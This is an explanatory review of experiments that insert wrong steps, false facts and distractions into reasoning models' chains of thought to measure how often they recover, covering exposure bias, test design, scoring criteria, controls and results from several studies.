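# Testing whether reasoning models recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning

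## What does it mean to insert a mistake into a model's reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out long reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and call models trained this way reasoning models. A trace can run to thousands of words, and mistakes such as an arithmetic error or a misremembered formula can appear anywhere in it. The final answer is then usually right only if the model corrects the mistake later in the trace.

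Error injection tests whether a model recovers from mistakes in its reasoning. An experimenter puts a wrong or misleading passage into a reasoning trace, lets the model continue from there, and checks its final answer against the correct one. The recovery rate is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, on questions the model can solve without interference. The first experiments of this kind, in 2023 and 2024, were designed to test whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning at all. Researchers have since begun to study recovery for its own sake, partly because mistakes can enter traces in ordinary use. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) points out that traces increasingly contain text the model did not produce, such as search results and the output of other programs, and some of that text will be wrong.

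Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) for anyone to run. These models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and the test questions come from mathematics, science, logic and programming. It is mostly unknown how far the findings apply to the larger commercial systems of 2026.

### Writing one token at a time

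A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the text. Because the draws are random, the same question can lead to different traces and answers on different runs, so experimenters usually sample several continuations of each altered trace.

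A token stays in the text once the program has drawn it, and every later token depends on it. A model can therefore correct a mistake only by writing more, first withdrawing the earlier sentence and then redoing the step.

The model also receives no label showing which tokens came from its own draws and which somebody typed in, and this makes prefilling possible. Prefilling means writing the first part of a model's output for it and letting it continue from there. With q for the question, r_own for the opening of the model's own trace and r_ins for the inserted passage, Li and Goyal's set-up comes to this:

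(r, a) ~ M( · | q, [r_own, r_ins])

The model M receives the question, its own opening and the insertion, then generates the rest of the trace r and the answer a. The question remains in its context unchanged throughout. In a related test, truncation, the experimenter cuts the trace short without adding anything, then either asks for the answer immediately or lets the model continue.

### A false fact about a two-digit number

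von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, print an example that shows what an injection looks like. The problem is to find a two-digit number such that, with a 5 written in front of it, it becomes a three-digit number 12 less than nine times the original. Call the number N. A 5 in front adds 500, so

500 + N = 9N − 12

and 8N = 512, which makes N = 64. The check works: 564 is 12 less than 576.

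The model in their example has 14 billion parameters and learned to reason from traces by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It began sensibly by writing the unknown number as 10a + b. The experimenters split its trace into steps at the blank lines, kept roughly the first 30 per cent, and inserted a fabricated fact into the last step they kept. This "fact" was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. Then they let the model resume.

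Suppose the continuation relies on the false fact. Then 9N = 500 + N − 10, so 8N = 490 and N = 61.25, which is not a two-digit number. Rounding to 61 does not help, because 500 + 61 is 561, while 9 × 61 − 12 is 537. The contradiction is even easier to see if the continuation compares the false fact with the condition in the problem. The problem requires 9N to be 12 more than 500 + N, but the false fact makes it 10 less, and no number satisfies both. Testing one number also refutes the general claim, because nine times 20 is 180 and the claim requires 510.

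The evidence against the inserted mistake is therefore easy to find. In the printed example, the model's continuation began "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and correctly restated the condition from the problem.

Other wrong steps would be harder to detect. If the inserted step had been the equation 500 + N = 9N − 20, the algebra would have given N = 65, a whole number with two digits, and the model could have found the error only by checking the equation against the wording of the problem. Two insertions of the same length into the same trace can differ this much in difficulty, and a single recovery rate averages over such differences.

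Inserted mistakes also differ in where they come from. Text is on-policy if the tested model would itself produce it at that point, and off-policy if it comes from elsewhere. The false fact is off-policy because a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, was prompted to write it. An on-policy mistake in the same trace might be writing 10 instead of 12 in the equation, which leads to N = 63.75. Li and Goyal's distractions fall somewhere between. Each is a passage the tested model wrote for a different question, pasted into its trace for this one, so the style is the model's own but the content is out of place.

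### Three training regimes

All these models begin with pretraining. The training program goes through an enormous body of text, mostly by people, and at each position adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity it minimises is the sum, over all positions, of

−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

During training, a model predicts each token from the real tokens that come before it in the training text, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have guessed wrongly at position 50, the training program supplies the true token there before the model predicts the token at position 51.

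Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same formula to a smaller, chosen set of example texts. In distillation, the examples are reasoning traces written by a stronger teacher model, which the weaker student learns to reproduce. In the usual recipe, as described in *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes traces for a large set of hard problems, developers filter them, and the student trains on what remains. The sets vary greatly in size. Among the models Li and Goyal tested, LIMO-32B trained on 817 examples and the two OpenThinker3 models on 1.2 million.

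In outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a question instead of from example texts. Each attempt gets a reward that depends on whether the final answer is right. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the two-digit problem and six end in 64. The update raises the probability of the tokens in those six attempts and lowers it for the other two. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average here is 0.75, so a right attempt is 0.25 above it and a wrong one is 0.75 below. The reward does not indicate which line of a failed attempt went wrong.

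Developers often combine RL with distillation. Von Recum and colleagues define a reasoning model as one that learned to write long traces through RL, or one distilled from such a model. Li and Goyal's list includes QwQ-32B, a pretrained model further trained with RL, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, a distilled model further trained with RL.

### Exposure bias

Researchers described a weakness of teacher forcing well before reasoning models existed. An early account comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) tested its methods on video games, including a racing game. A program might, for example, learn to steer from recordings of a good driver, which show the car only where a good driver keeps it. When the program steers slightly wrong, the car ends up somewhere the recordings never showed.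 The program has no example to copy there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test cases come from the same source, but here the learner's own actions determine what it faces next.

An imitation learner that errs with probability ε at each step, measured on situations the expert would meet, would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps if mistakes had no consequences. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the earlier paper's result that the expected number can reach T²ε. For ε = 1% and T = 100, the expected number is one mistake if mistakes have no consequences, and it can reach 100, a mistake at every step, if they do. They also cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula, which gives about 29 mistakes for the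 same values. The formula fits a sequence in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake, a description that also suits reasoning traces well.

Ross and colleagues also work out when the damage stays small. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the extra cost over the whole task is at most uTε. If the expert could return to normal within a few steps of the mistake, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of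 T. Mathematical rough work looks like the favourable case, since a competent mathematician who finds a wrong line strikes it out and loses a minute. But a learner trained on clean examples may not have a low error rate in the situations that follow its own mistakes, which the bound also requires.

Two 2015 papers brought the problem into text generation. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) observed that an early mistake becomes part of the model's input and can put it in a state that training never covered. To address this, they replaced some of the true preceding tokens with the model's own guesses during training, rarely at first and then more often. On image captions, this raised a standard score of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Training on the model's own guesses from the start scored only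 11.2, because an untrained model's guesses are close to random.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, defined exposure bias as what happens when a model in training sees only the training data and never its own predictions. They avoided it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generated whole sequences and received a reward at the end. They too had to start with ordinary next-word training and shift to RL gradually. Developers today also use RL after pretraining.

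Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed that teacher forcing is mathematically equivalent to copying an expert in imitation learning, so the bounds Tε and T²ε also apply to text. They then measured accumulated error in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that it grew almost quadratically with length. However, the expert they compared it to was another copy of GPT-2 with extra training. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They compared a model's continuations of real text with its continuations of its own text and found almost no difference in quality, and the gap did not widen as the opening grew longer. The model still wrote fairly good prose when they scrambled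 the opening's word order, and they credited language models with a "self-recovery ability".

Both studies concern open-ended prose. A paragraph about an air marshal can become fluent again after a garbled opening, even if the garbled part is never repaired, because nothing later depends on it. In the two-digit problem, however, a wrong equation affects the next line and, through it, the answer. For reasoning traces, Wang and colleagues report that a distilled student's next-token probabilities on its own traces drift away from those on its teacher's traces as the text gets longer. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since two traces that have taken different routes call for different next words even if both are sound.

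### What a small error rate does to a long trace

Some arithmetic shows why repair matters so much. Suppose a trace has 100 steps and each goes wrong with probability 1%. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now suppose that the model repairs 80% of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls to 0.2%, and 0.998¹⁰⁰ is 82%. The error rate per step is the same in both cases. The effect grows with length:

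| Share of mistakes repaired | Sound after 100 steps | Sound after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |

A model that repairs four out of five mistakes can write a reasoning trace five times as long as a model that repairs none, with the same risk of leaving a mistake unrepaired.

These figures assume that every step has the same chance of going wrong whatever came before it, that every mistake has the same chance of repair, and that a repaired mistake leaves no damage behind. Exposure bias would violate the first assumption, because one mistake would make the next more likely. If this happens, the true figures for models that rarely repair their mistakes are worse than the table's. Mistakes also tend to cluster in hard questions, which has the opposite effect because the same number of errors then falls on fewer traces.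 The repair share from an injection experiment can't simply be used in the table, because it measures how often a model repairs mistakes the experimenter supplied, and the table needs the rate for the model's own mistakes.

### Why the training regime might matter

Exposure bias suggests that RL-trained models should recover from mistakes more often than distilled ones. A distilled student has trained on its teacher's traces, which developers commonly filter for right answers. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, raise the concern that such a student has no reliable way to recover once its own output strays from what the teacher would write. An RL-trained model has trained on its own attempts, some of which contain slips. An attempt that repairs its slip in a later line earns the full reward, so training strengthens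 the repair along with everything else in that attempt.

RL-trained models may not recover from inserted mistakes any better than distilled ones. A trace that reaches the right answer can still contain mistakes, and when a teacher model backtracks in its traces, its students see examples of backtracking. Von Recum and colleagues found expressions of doubt in about 15% of sentences in unaltered traces, and most of the models they tested were distilled. RL rewards the right answer however the model reaches it, so it may teach a model to avoid slips, which would leave few repairs for training to strengthen. A fabricated fact from another model is also as foreign to an RL-trained model as to a distilled one, so training on its own mistakes may do little to help an RL-trained model recover.

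Comparing published models cannot isolate the effect of the training regime on recovery, because the models also differ in size, training data and starting point. Of the fifteen published models Li and Goyal compared, AM-Thinking-32B was the strongest on mathematics benchmarks but the second worst at recovering on mathematics. It was trained by distillation on 2.84 million examples and then by RL on 54,000 questions, and its recovery score alone does not show which stage is to blame. Li and Goyal therefore also trained their own models, changing one factor at a time.

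## How is a recovery test built and scored?

Li and Goyal inserted distractions into the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small distilled model, on two sets of mathematics questions. The model recovered from 98.4% of the distractions on one set and 74.6% on the other, though the distractions were of the same kind and only the rule for choosing the questions differed. An experimenter must also choose whose reasoning to alter, what to insert and where, and how many continuations to sample. Each of these choices can change the recovery rate by many points.

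### Which questions to keep

A wrong answer after an injection is weak evidence of a failure to recover if the model could not solve the question anyway. Experimenters therefore usually keep only questions that the model has solved without interference, but they differ on how reliably it must have solved them. Li and Goyal's easier set contains questions that each of their fifteen models solved in all eight attempts. They chose the harder set separately for each model from questions it had solved at least once, favouring those it solved less often.

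Questions kept after a single success include some that the model got right by luck. Suppose a model's chance p of solving a question ranges evenly from 0 to 1 over a large collection. The model tries each question once, and the experimenter keeps the ones it got right. Questions with a high p are more likely to get through, but the average p among those kept is still only

∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

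If the experimenter reruns the kept questions without changing the reasoning, accuracy falls from 100% to about 67%, so an injection with no effect would appear to lower accuracy by 33 points. Keeping only questions that the model solves eight times out of eight raises average accuracy on the rerun to (1/10) / (1/9) = 0.9, which shrinks the false drop to 10 points. Real test sets hold more questions that a model nearly always solves, so the distortion is usually smaller.

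Von Recum and colleagues kept 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models had answered correctly, and argue that any later errors must come from their interventions. That does not quite follow, because a model that answers a problem correctly once may still get it wrong the next time, as the arithmetic above shows. Luck matters little for the strong models, which will nearly always solve a problem that the weakest can solve. The weakest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is the most likely to have answered some of these problems correctly by luck, which may explain part of its lower score.

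On Li and Goyal's harder sets, question difficulty had a large effect on Qwen3-1.7B's recovery. It recovered 91.3% of the time on questions it had solved eight times out of eight, and 40.9% on questions it had solved only once in eight. As they point out, a model that sets the distraction aside must still solve the question. For LIMO-32B, which was distilled from 817 examples, the two figures were 15.4% and 15.3%, so question difficulty can't explain its poor recovery.

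A strict filter leaves easy questions. Results on problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves every time are weak evidence of how a larger model recovers on harder problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead kept the 131 of 500 questions that each of five models got right at least once and wrong at least once in 32 attempts.

### Whose trace to alter

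Von Recum and colleagues, like Li and Goyal, insert a passage partway through a trace that the tested model wrote itself. Other experimenters insert it at the start, before the model has written anything. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole passages of reasoning this way in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*. Von Recum and colleagues object that this resembles an attack through the prompt more than a slip in the model's own work. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also inserted errors at the start in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They had GPT-5 write one arithmetic error per question, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and gave every model the same errors.

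Models are easier to compare when they all continue identical text. When each model continues its own trace, the models differ both in how well they recover and in what they are recovering from. Von Recum and colleagues tried to separate the two by having one model continue another's altered trace. They found that the model continuing the trace mattered far more than the model that wrote the opening. QwQ-32B, a strong model trained with RL, reached the right answer on 97.1% of problems when it continued the weakest model's traces, by a majority criterion explained below. The weakest model reached 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, hardly better than its 65.3% on its own.

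### What to insert

Yang and colleagues ranked their insertions by how much checking it takes to see that something is wrong. A reader can dismiss vague rambling ("I know the answer to this") without looking at the question, and can spot reasoning about a different topic by glancing at the question. A solution to a slightly altered question requires a closer comparison. In their example, the original question is to find p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5, but the inserted reasoning computes p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3. To catch a wrong solution to the right question, the reader has to check the mathematics.

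The wrong solutions came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that attempted each question five times, and one failed attempt was kept for each question it got wrong. It never failed on 824 of the 2,064 questions, so those were dropped. The remaining 1,240 include 188 of the 198 graduate-level science questions but only 146 of the 500 from a standard mathematics set. The questions therefore differ between types of insertion, and accuracy after a wrong solution is comparable only with the tested model's normal accuracy on the same 1,240 questions.

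Insertions without errors are also useful. Von Recum and colleagues scattered random characters through a step until they made up a third of it, replaced a step with a Wikipedia paragraph, and added a correct step written by another model. They also paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut, whereas their other interventions changed only the last step. GPT-5.1 compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. A small loss after paraphrasing could therefore come from altered content as well as altered wording.

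Automatic insertion can also produce an "error" that is correct. Von Recum and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to write a plausible but wrong next step for the two-digit problem. The example they print says that the three-digit number is 500 plus the original number, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number", exactly as the problem states. A model that accepts this step and continues to the correct answer, 64, would count as having recovered, although there was nothing to recover from. One example doesn't show how often this happened. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports an experiment with human readers in which each altered trace was checked by hand to confirm that it held exactly one intended error. That was practical with nine problems. In a study with millions of continuations, like von Recum and colleagues', checking a sample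 of the insertions by hand would at least give an estimate of how often insertion fails.

Li and Goyal take their distractions from other questions, which avoids the difficulty because a model that follows one to the end will almost always get the original question wrong. Multiple-choice questions are the exception. About two thirds of Yang and colleagues' questions have four options, so a model that is completely lost can still score 25% on them by guessing. They inspected 30 right answers that a 70-billion-parameter model gave after short irrelevant passages, and attributed five to chance.

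Recovery can also be tested without inserting a mistake, by truncating a model's own wrong attempt. *Failure-Prefix Conditioning* keeps the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the attempt, and samples 32 continuations from each cut. This tests the model on its own mistakes, which an inserted passage may not resemble. However, a given prefix may not yet contain the mistake, and someone has to read and label it to find out.

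### Where, and how long

Von Recum and colleagues place a cut by its share of the trace's length. With steps R₁ to Rₙ, step i ends at

t_i = (|R₁| + … + |R_i|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|)

where |R| is a step's length in characters, and they cut at the steps nearest to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Li and Goyal use 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The earliest position can behave quite differently from the rest: R1-Qwen-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, recovered 21.0% of the time when the distraction came first and 70.5% when it came after a fifth of the model's own reasoning. An average over positions conceals such a gap.

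Late insertions have a different problem. The trace may already have stated the right answer, so the model can recover by copying it. Li and Goyal had a similar problem in a companion test that gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning. The right answer was already in 18.6% of those openings.

The inserted passages range from one line in Phan and colleagues' experiment to a complete piece of reasoning, including a final answer, in some of Yang and colleagues' experiments. Models generally recover less often from longer distractions. With the insertion at the 20% position, R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered from 40.8% of distractions that were a fifth of a trace long and from 26.0% of those twice that length. Long passages also leave fewer tokens for the continuation, which is partly why Li and Goyal, who allow 32,000 tokens, kept their standard distraction short. If a model runs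 out of tokens while it is still recovering, the test records a failure.

Similar wording makes an insertion more natural when placed just before it and easier to reject when placed just after it. Li and Goyal put "Wait. Let me think" before each distraction, so that it reads as the model changing its mind. In one variant, Yang and colleagues put "But wait, let me think again" after the insertion as a correction cue, meant to prompt the model to re-examine the preceding text.

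### Whether the model may go on reasoning

Reasoning models write a marker at the end of their reasoning and then give the answer. Yang and colleagues leave out this marker, so the model can keep reasoning before it answers. A model can also recover after the marker. In 9 of the 30 successes that Yang and colleagues inspected, it worked the question out again in its response. Phan and colleagues therefore score the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately, which gives four possible outcomes, including wrong reasoning with a right answer. In one variant they also hid the question, so the model had only the corrupted reasoning to work from.

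Ending the reasoning section immediately shows what the model can answer from the text so far. Li and Goyal did this on programming questions, using partial reasoning written by stronger models. When R1-Qwen-1.5B received 80% of the stronger model's reasoning, it passed 66.0% of the time if it had to answer at once and 60.8% if it could reason further. Its successes evidently came more from the text it was given than from anything it added. The same comparison in a recovery test would show how many right answers needed further reasoning.

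Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, apply this comparison to unaltered traces. They froze each trace every 256 tokens, took an immediate answer, and compared it with the answers after four continuations of 256 tokens each. When the immediate answer was wrong, Qwen3-8B's continuations corrected it 26.6% of the time. The paper's "recovery" therefore includes cases where the immediate answer was wrong only because the model had not finished reasoning. They also counted damage, where a continuation turns a right answer wrong. This happened in 1.4% of Qwen3-8B's continuations from right answers, even though no mistake had been inserted.

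### Turning answers into a score

Suppose there are n questions and N continuations for each, and K_i of the continuations for question i reach the right answer. Accuracy after injection is

A_inj = (1/n) × Σ (K_i / N)

The **accuracy drop** is A₀ − A_inj, where A₀ is the model's accuracy without interference and A_inj is its accuracy on the same questions after the insertion. Yang and colleagues use this measure and include questions the model gets wrong even without interference. Their largest drop is 92% of the original accuracy, not 92 percentage points. When the test includes only questions the model can solve without interference, A_inj is the **recovery rate**.

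Von Recum and colleagues give each question a yes or no under one of three criteria and report the share of questions that pass:

- at-least-once robust: K ≥ 1
- majority robust: K ≥ ⌊N/2⌋ + 1, which is 5 when N = 8
- all robust: K = N

The three can differ enormously for the same model. If every continuation succeeds independently with probability 0.7 and N = 8, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁸, or almost exactly 1. The chance of five or more is 0.81, and the chance of eight is 0.7⁸ = 0.06. Other success rates give:

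| Success rate per continuation | At least one of 8 | Majority (5 or more) | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

Von Recum and colleagues chiefly report majority robustness because it is less sensitive to an occasional unlucky draw. For the same reason, a model can score 99% even if one continuation in ten goes wrong. Majority robustness also lowers the scores of models near the middle, because a four-four tie counts as a failure.

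Together, the three criteria show whether a model recovers consistently on the same question, which an average can't show. If a model always recovers on 70% of questions and never on the rest, its average is 0.7 and all three criteria give 0.70. A model with the same average but a wide gap between at-least-once and all robustness sometimes recovers and sometimes fails on the same question.

The at-least-once criterion needs the most care because the recovery rate it gives rises with the number of continuations. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) calls a failed trace "locally recoverable" if any of several new continuations from the last valid step is right. This shows that the model can still reach the answer, but not that it is likely to. For their wrong answers, Chu and colleagues report a recovery rate of 26.6% for a single continuation by Qwen3-8B and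 35.7% for at least one of four. If all the cases had been equally recoverable, the second figure would have been 1 − 0.734⁴, or 71%. The much smaller rise means that some cases recovered repeatedly, while most did not recover in any of the four continuations.

Recovery also takes tokens. Von Recum and colleagues measure the **extra reasoning length** as

100 × (L_altered − L_inserted − L_original) / L_original

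If the original trace had 1,000 tokens and the altered one has 1,500, of which the experimenter inserted 100, the extra length is 40%.

### The control: continuing from the unaltered prefix

When a mistake is inserted halfway through a trace, the control should cut the trace at the same place, insert nothing, and sample the same number of continuations with the same settings. The question and the model's own opening are then identical in both conditions. Rerunning from the question alone would correct for lucky successes, but not for the head start the model gets from having already written half of a successful attempt.

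Suppose the control continuations are right 90% of the time and the injected ones 72%. The injection lowers accuracy by 18 points, and the **relative recovery** is 72/90 = 80%. Someone who assumed the model would otherwise always be right, because the experimenter had kept only questions it had solved, would calculate a 28-point drop and wrongly attribute 10 points of ordinary failure to the injection. Both the difference and the ratio are worth reporting, because a control score of 30% and an injected score of 24% also give a relative recovery of 80%, with a drop of only 6 points.

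The test needs a control at every insertion position, because the control's success rate normally rises as the model is given more of a successful trace. A single control at the start would make late insertions look less harmful than they are.

A third condition, in which a correct step written by another model is inserted at the same place, separates the effect of the error from the effect of the interruption. If that condition scored 86% in the example, the foreign text would account for 4 of the 18 points and the error for 14. This condition matters for interpreting Von Recum and colleagues' results on length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote 390% more reasoning than in its original trace after a wrong step and 404% more after a correct one, so the error did not cause the extra length. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B the figures were 10% and 1%, so the error probably did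 lengthen its reasoning.

A recovery test can also cut a model's own failed trace and have the model continue from the unaltered prefix, with nothing inserted. The natural control is then a fresh start. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed traces by Qwen3-4B, on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, at ten equally spaced points. It compared the success rate over 16 continuations from each prefix with V₀, the success rate from the question alone. When the rate from a prefix is below V₀, the model would do better to start over. In the traces the paper plots, success was high from the early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

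The margin of error for any such difference needs to account for the fact that answers to the same question tend to agree. Suppose a test runs eight continuations of each of 200 questions, and 72% of the 1,600 answers are right. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin would be about 2 points either way. If continuations of a question always agreed, there would be only 200 independent observations, and the margin would be about 6 points. Chu and colleagues handle this by resampling whole problems, with all their continuations, 2,000 times. This gives an interval of 22.5% to 31.6% for their 26.6% result.

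### What each choice can and cannot reveal

| Choice | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved once | Recovery across a range of difficulty | The injection's own cost, unless there is a control |
| Questions solved 8 times out of 8 | The injection's cost, with little luck mixed in | Recovery on hard questions |
| Same text at the start for all models | Which models cope better with identical text | Recovery partway through a model's own work |
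| Insertion into the model's own trace | Recovery partway through a model's own work | Differences between models apart from differences between their traces |
| Another question's reasoning | Whether the model returns to its question | Whether it can find a subtle error |
| Arithmetic slip or false fact | Whether it overcomes one definite error | Whether it escapes a long detour |
| Noise or paraphrase | Sensitivity to form | Ability to correct errors |
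| Cut in the model's own failed trace | Recovery from its own mistakes | Which step was wrong, unless someone labels it |
| Reasoning closed at once | What the text so far already supports | Repair through further reasoning |

### A checklist for published tests

- **Questions.** How often does the model solve them again when nobody interferes? "The model had solved every question" is not an answer to this.
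- **Control.** Did the experimenters sample continuations from the unaltered prefix, at each position they tested? Without these, treat the drop as an upper estimate of the injection's effect, particularly for weak models.
- **Insertions.** Did anyone check a sample by hand? Supposed errors can be correct, and supposedly harmless paraphrases can change the content.
- **Easy points.** Could the model guess the answer from a few options, or copy it from the part of the trace that came before the insertion?
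- **Score.** Is the figure an average success rate or the share of questions passing a threshold? For a threshold, look for N as well. At-least-once scores based on 4 and on 32 continuations are not comparable.
- **Token limit.** How many continuations hit it? Slow recoveries and failures look the same if the limit is tight.
- **Margin of error.** Did the experimenters resample questions or individual answers? Intervals based on individual answers are usually too narrow.
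- **Breakdown.** Are there separate results for each position and type of insertion? A single average can combine a model that fails only at the start with one that fails a little everywhere.

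## Do reasoning models recover from inserted mistakes and distractions?

Whether a model recovers depends heavily on what is inserted and where. R1-Qwen-32B (also called R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, still reached the right answer 97.5% of the time on competition mathematics when von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step a tenth of the way into its reasoning. Li and Goyal tested the same model on questions it had solved in all eight of its normal attempts. When they opened its reasoning with a passage about a different question, it reached the right answer only 21.0% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found severe losses in accuracy, and in some of their tests larger models did worse than smaller ones.

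### A single wrong step

Von Recum and colleagues altered each reasoning trace with seven interventions at each of five points, and sampled eight continuations of each altered version. They did this for nine models on 600 mathematics problems, which produced about 1.5 million continuations, and repeated the procedure on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. By their majority criterion, most models passed nearly every problem. The smallest model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, recovered least often. Early insertions generally did more damage than late ones.

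Their appendix also gives an average for each model, intervention and position. These averages appear to count single continuations rather than majority verdicts, since some are not multiples of 1/600. This makes them easier to compare with the other two studies. The table shows four models on the mathematics problems. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of right answers after an insertion at the 10% mark, and the second is for the 90% mark.

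| Inserted passage | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Qwen-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1 / 96.2 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 99.4 / 98.9 |
| Wrong step | 81.6 / 93.3 | 97.5 / 99.2 | 99.3 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 98.7 |
| False fact | 82.9 / 93.7 | 98.6 / 99.5 | 99.3 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 98.3 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0 / 83.1 | 94.4 / 95.1 | 93.2 / 95.7 | 84.7 / 76.5 |
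| One sentence opening an unrelated trace | 82.5 / 87.4 | 94.1 / 98.9 | 48.7 / 80.4 | 96.6 / 87.7 |

The same model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote both the correct and the wrong steps, so the difference between those two rows estimates how much the error itself lowers accuracy. The difference is about 3 points at each of the five positions for R1-Qwen-1.5B and never exceeds 1.3 points for the three 32B models. On the science questions, QwQ-32B was right 92.3% of the time after an early wrong step and 93.0% after an early correct step, so the error explains very little of the shortfall.

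These drops would be misleadingly small if many of the "wrong" steps were true, like the one the paper prints for the two-digit problem. In the appendix, von Recum and colleagues describe how they checked their paraphrases and the classifier they used to label expressions of doubt, but they describe no check of the wrong steps or the false facts. Even if half the wrong steps were harmless, a real one at the 10% mark would lower R1-Qwen-1.5B's score by about 7 points instead of 3.5, which is still modest. The false fact they print is indeed false, and false facts did no more damage than wrong steps. Strong models therefore probably recover from one planted error on problems they find easy, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

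Inserting several errors in a row did surprisingly little extra damage. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps from the 30% mark onwards and let the model write one paragraph between insertions. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, a model that LG AI Research trained with reinforcement learning, still answered correctly 99.1% of the time after five wrong steps. R1-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% after one wrong step to 84.9% after five, and R1-Qwen-1.5B fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

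If each insertion had independently ruined the same share of the continuations still on course, R1-Qwen-7B would have ended at 0.942⁵, or 74%, after five insertions, and R1-Qwen-1.5B at 10%. The actual decline was slower, partly because the figures after one insertion include failures that would have happened anyway. The number of these failures is unknown because there is no result without insertions. Some of the logic problems, such as those on formal fallacies, also have only two possible answers, so even a model thrown off by the insertions gets some of them right.

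The model-swap experiment is consistent with this. The model that continued a trace affected the score far more than the model that began it, as the results for QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen-1.5B showed. R1-Llama-8B scored between those two, passing 94.0% of problems when it continued its own altered traces, 93.8% when it continued QwQ-32B's, and 90.8% when it continued R1-Qwen-1.5B's. But every trace came from a successful attempt before it was altered. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a strong model could recover from a weak model's failed attempt, which would matter most if two models shared the work.

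### What recovery costs, and two exceptions

Recovery also takes extra reasoning, though less than the published averages suggest. Across the nine models, the trace grew by an average of 58% after a wrong step and 229% after an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus inflates both averages because it reasoned far longer after every intervention. Without it, the averages are 16% for a wrong step, 6% for a correct one and 180% for a Wikipedia paragraph. R1-Qwen-1.5B still raises the last average considerably, as it wrote 665% more after the Wikipedia paragraph, compared with 167% more for QwQ-32B and 53% more for EXAONE-Deep-32B.

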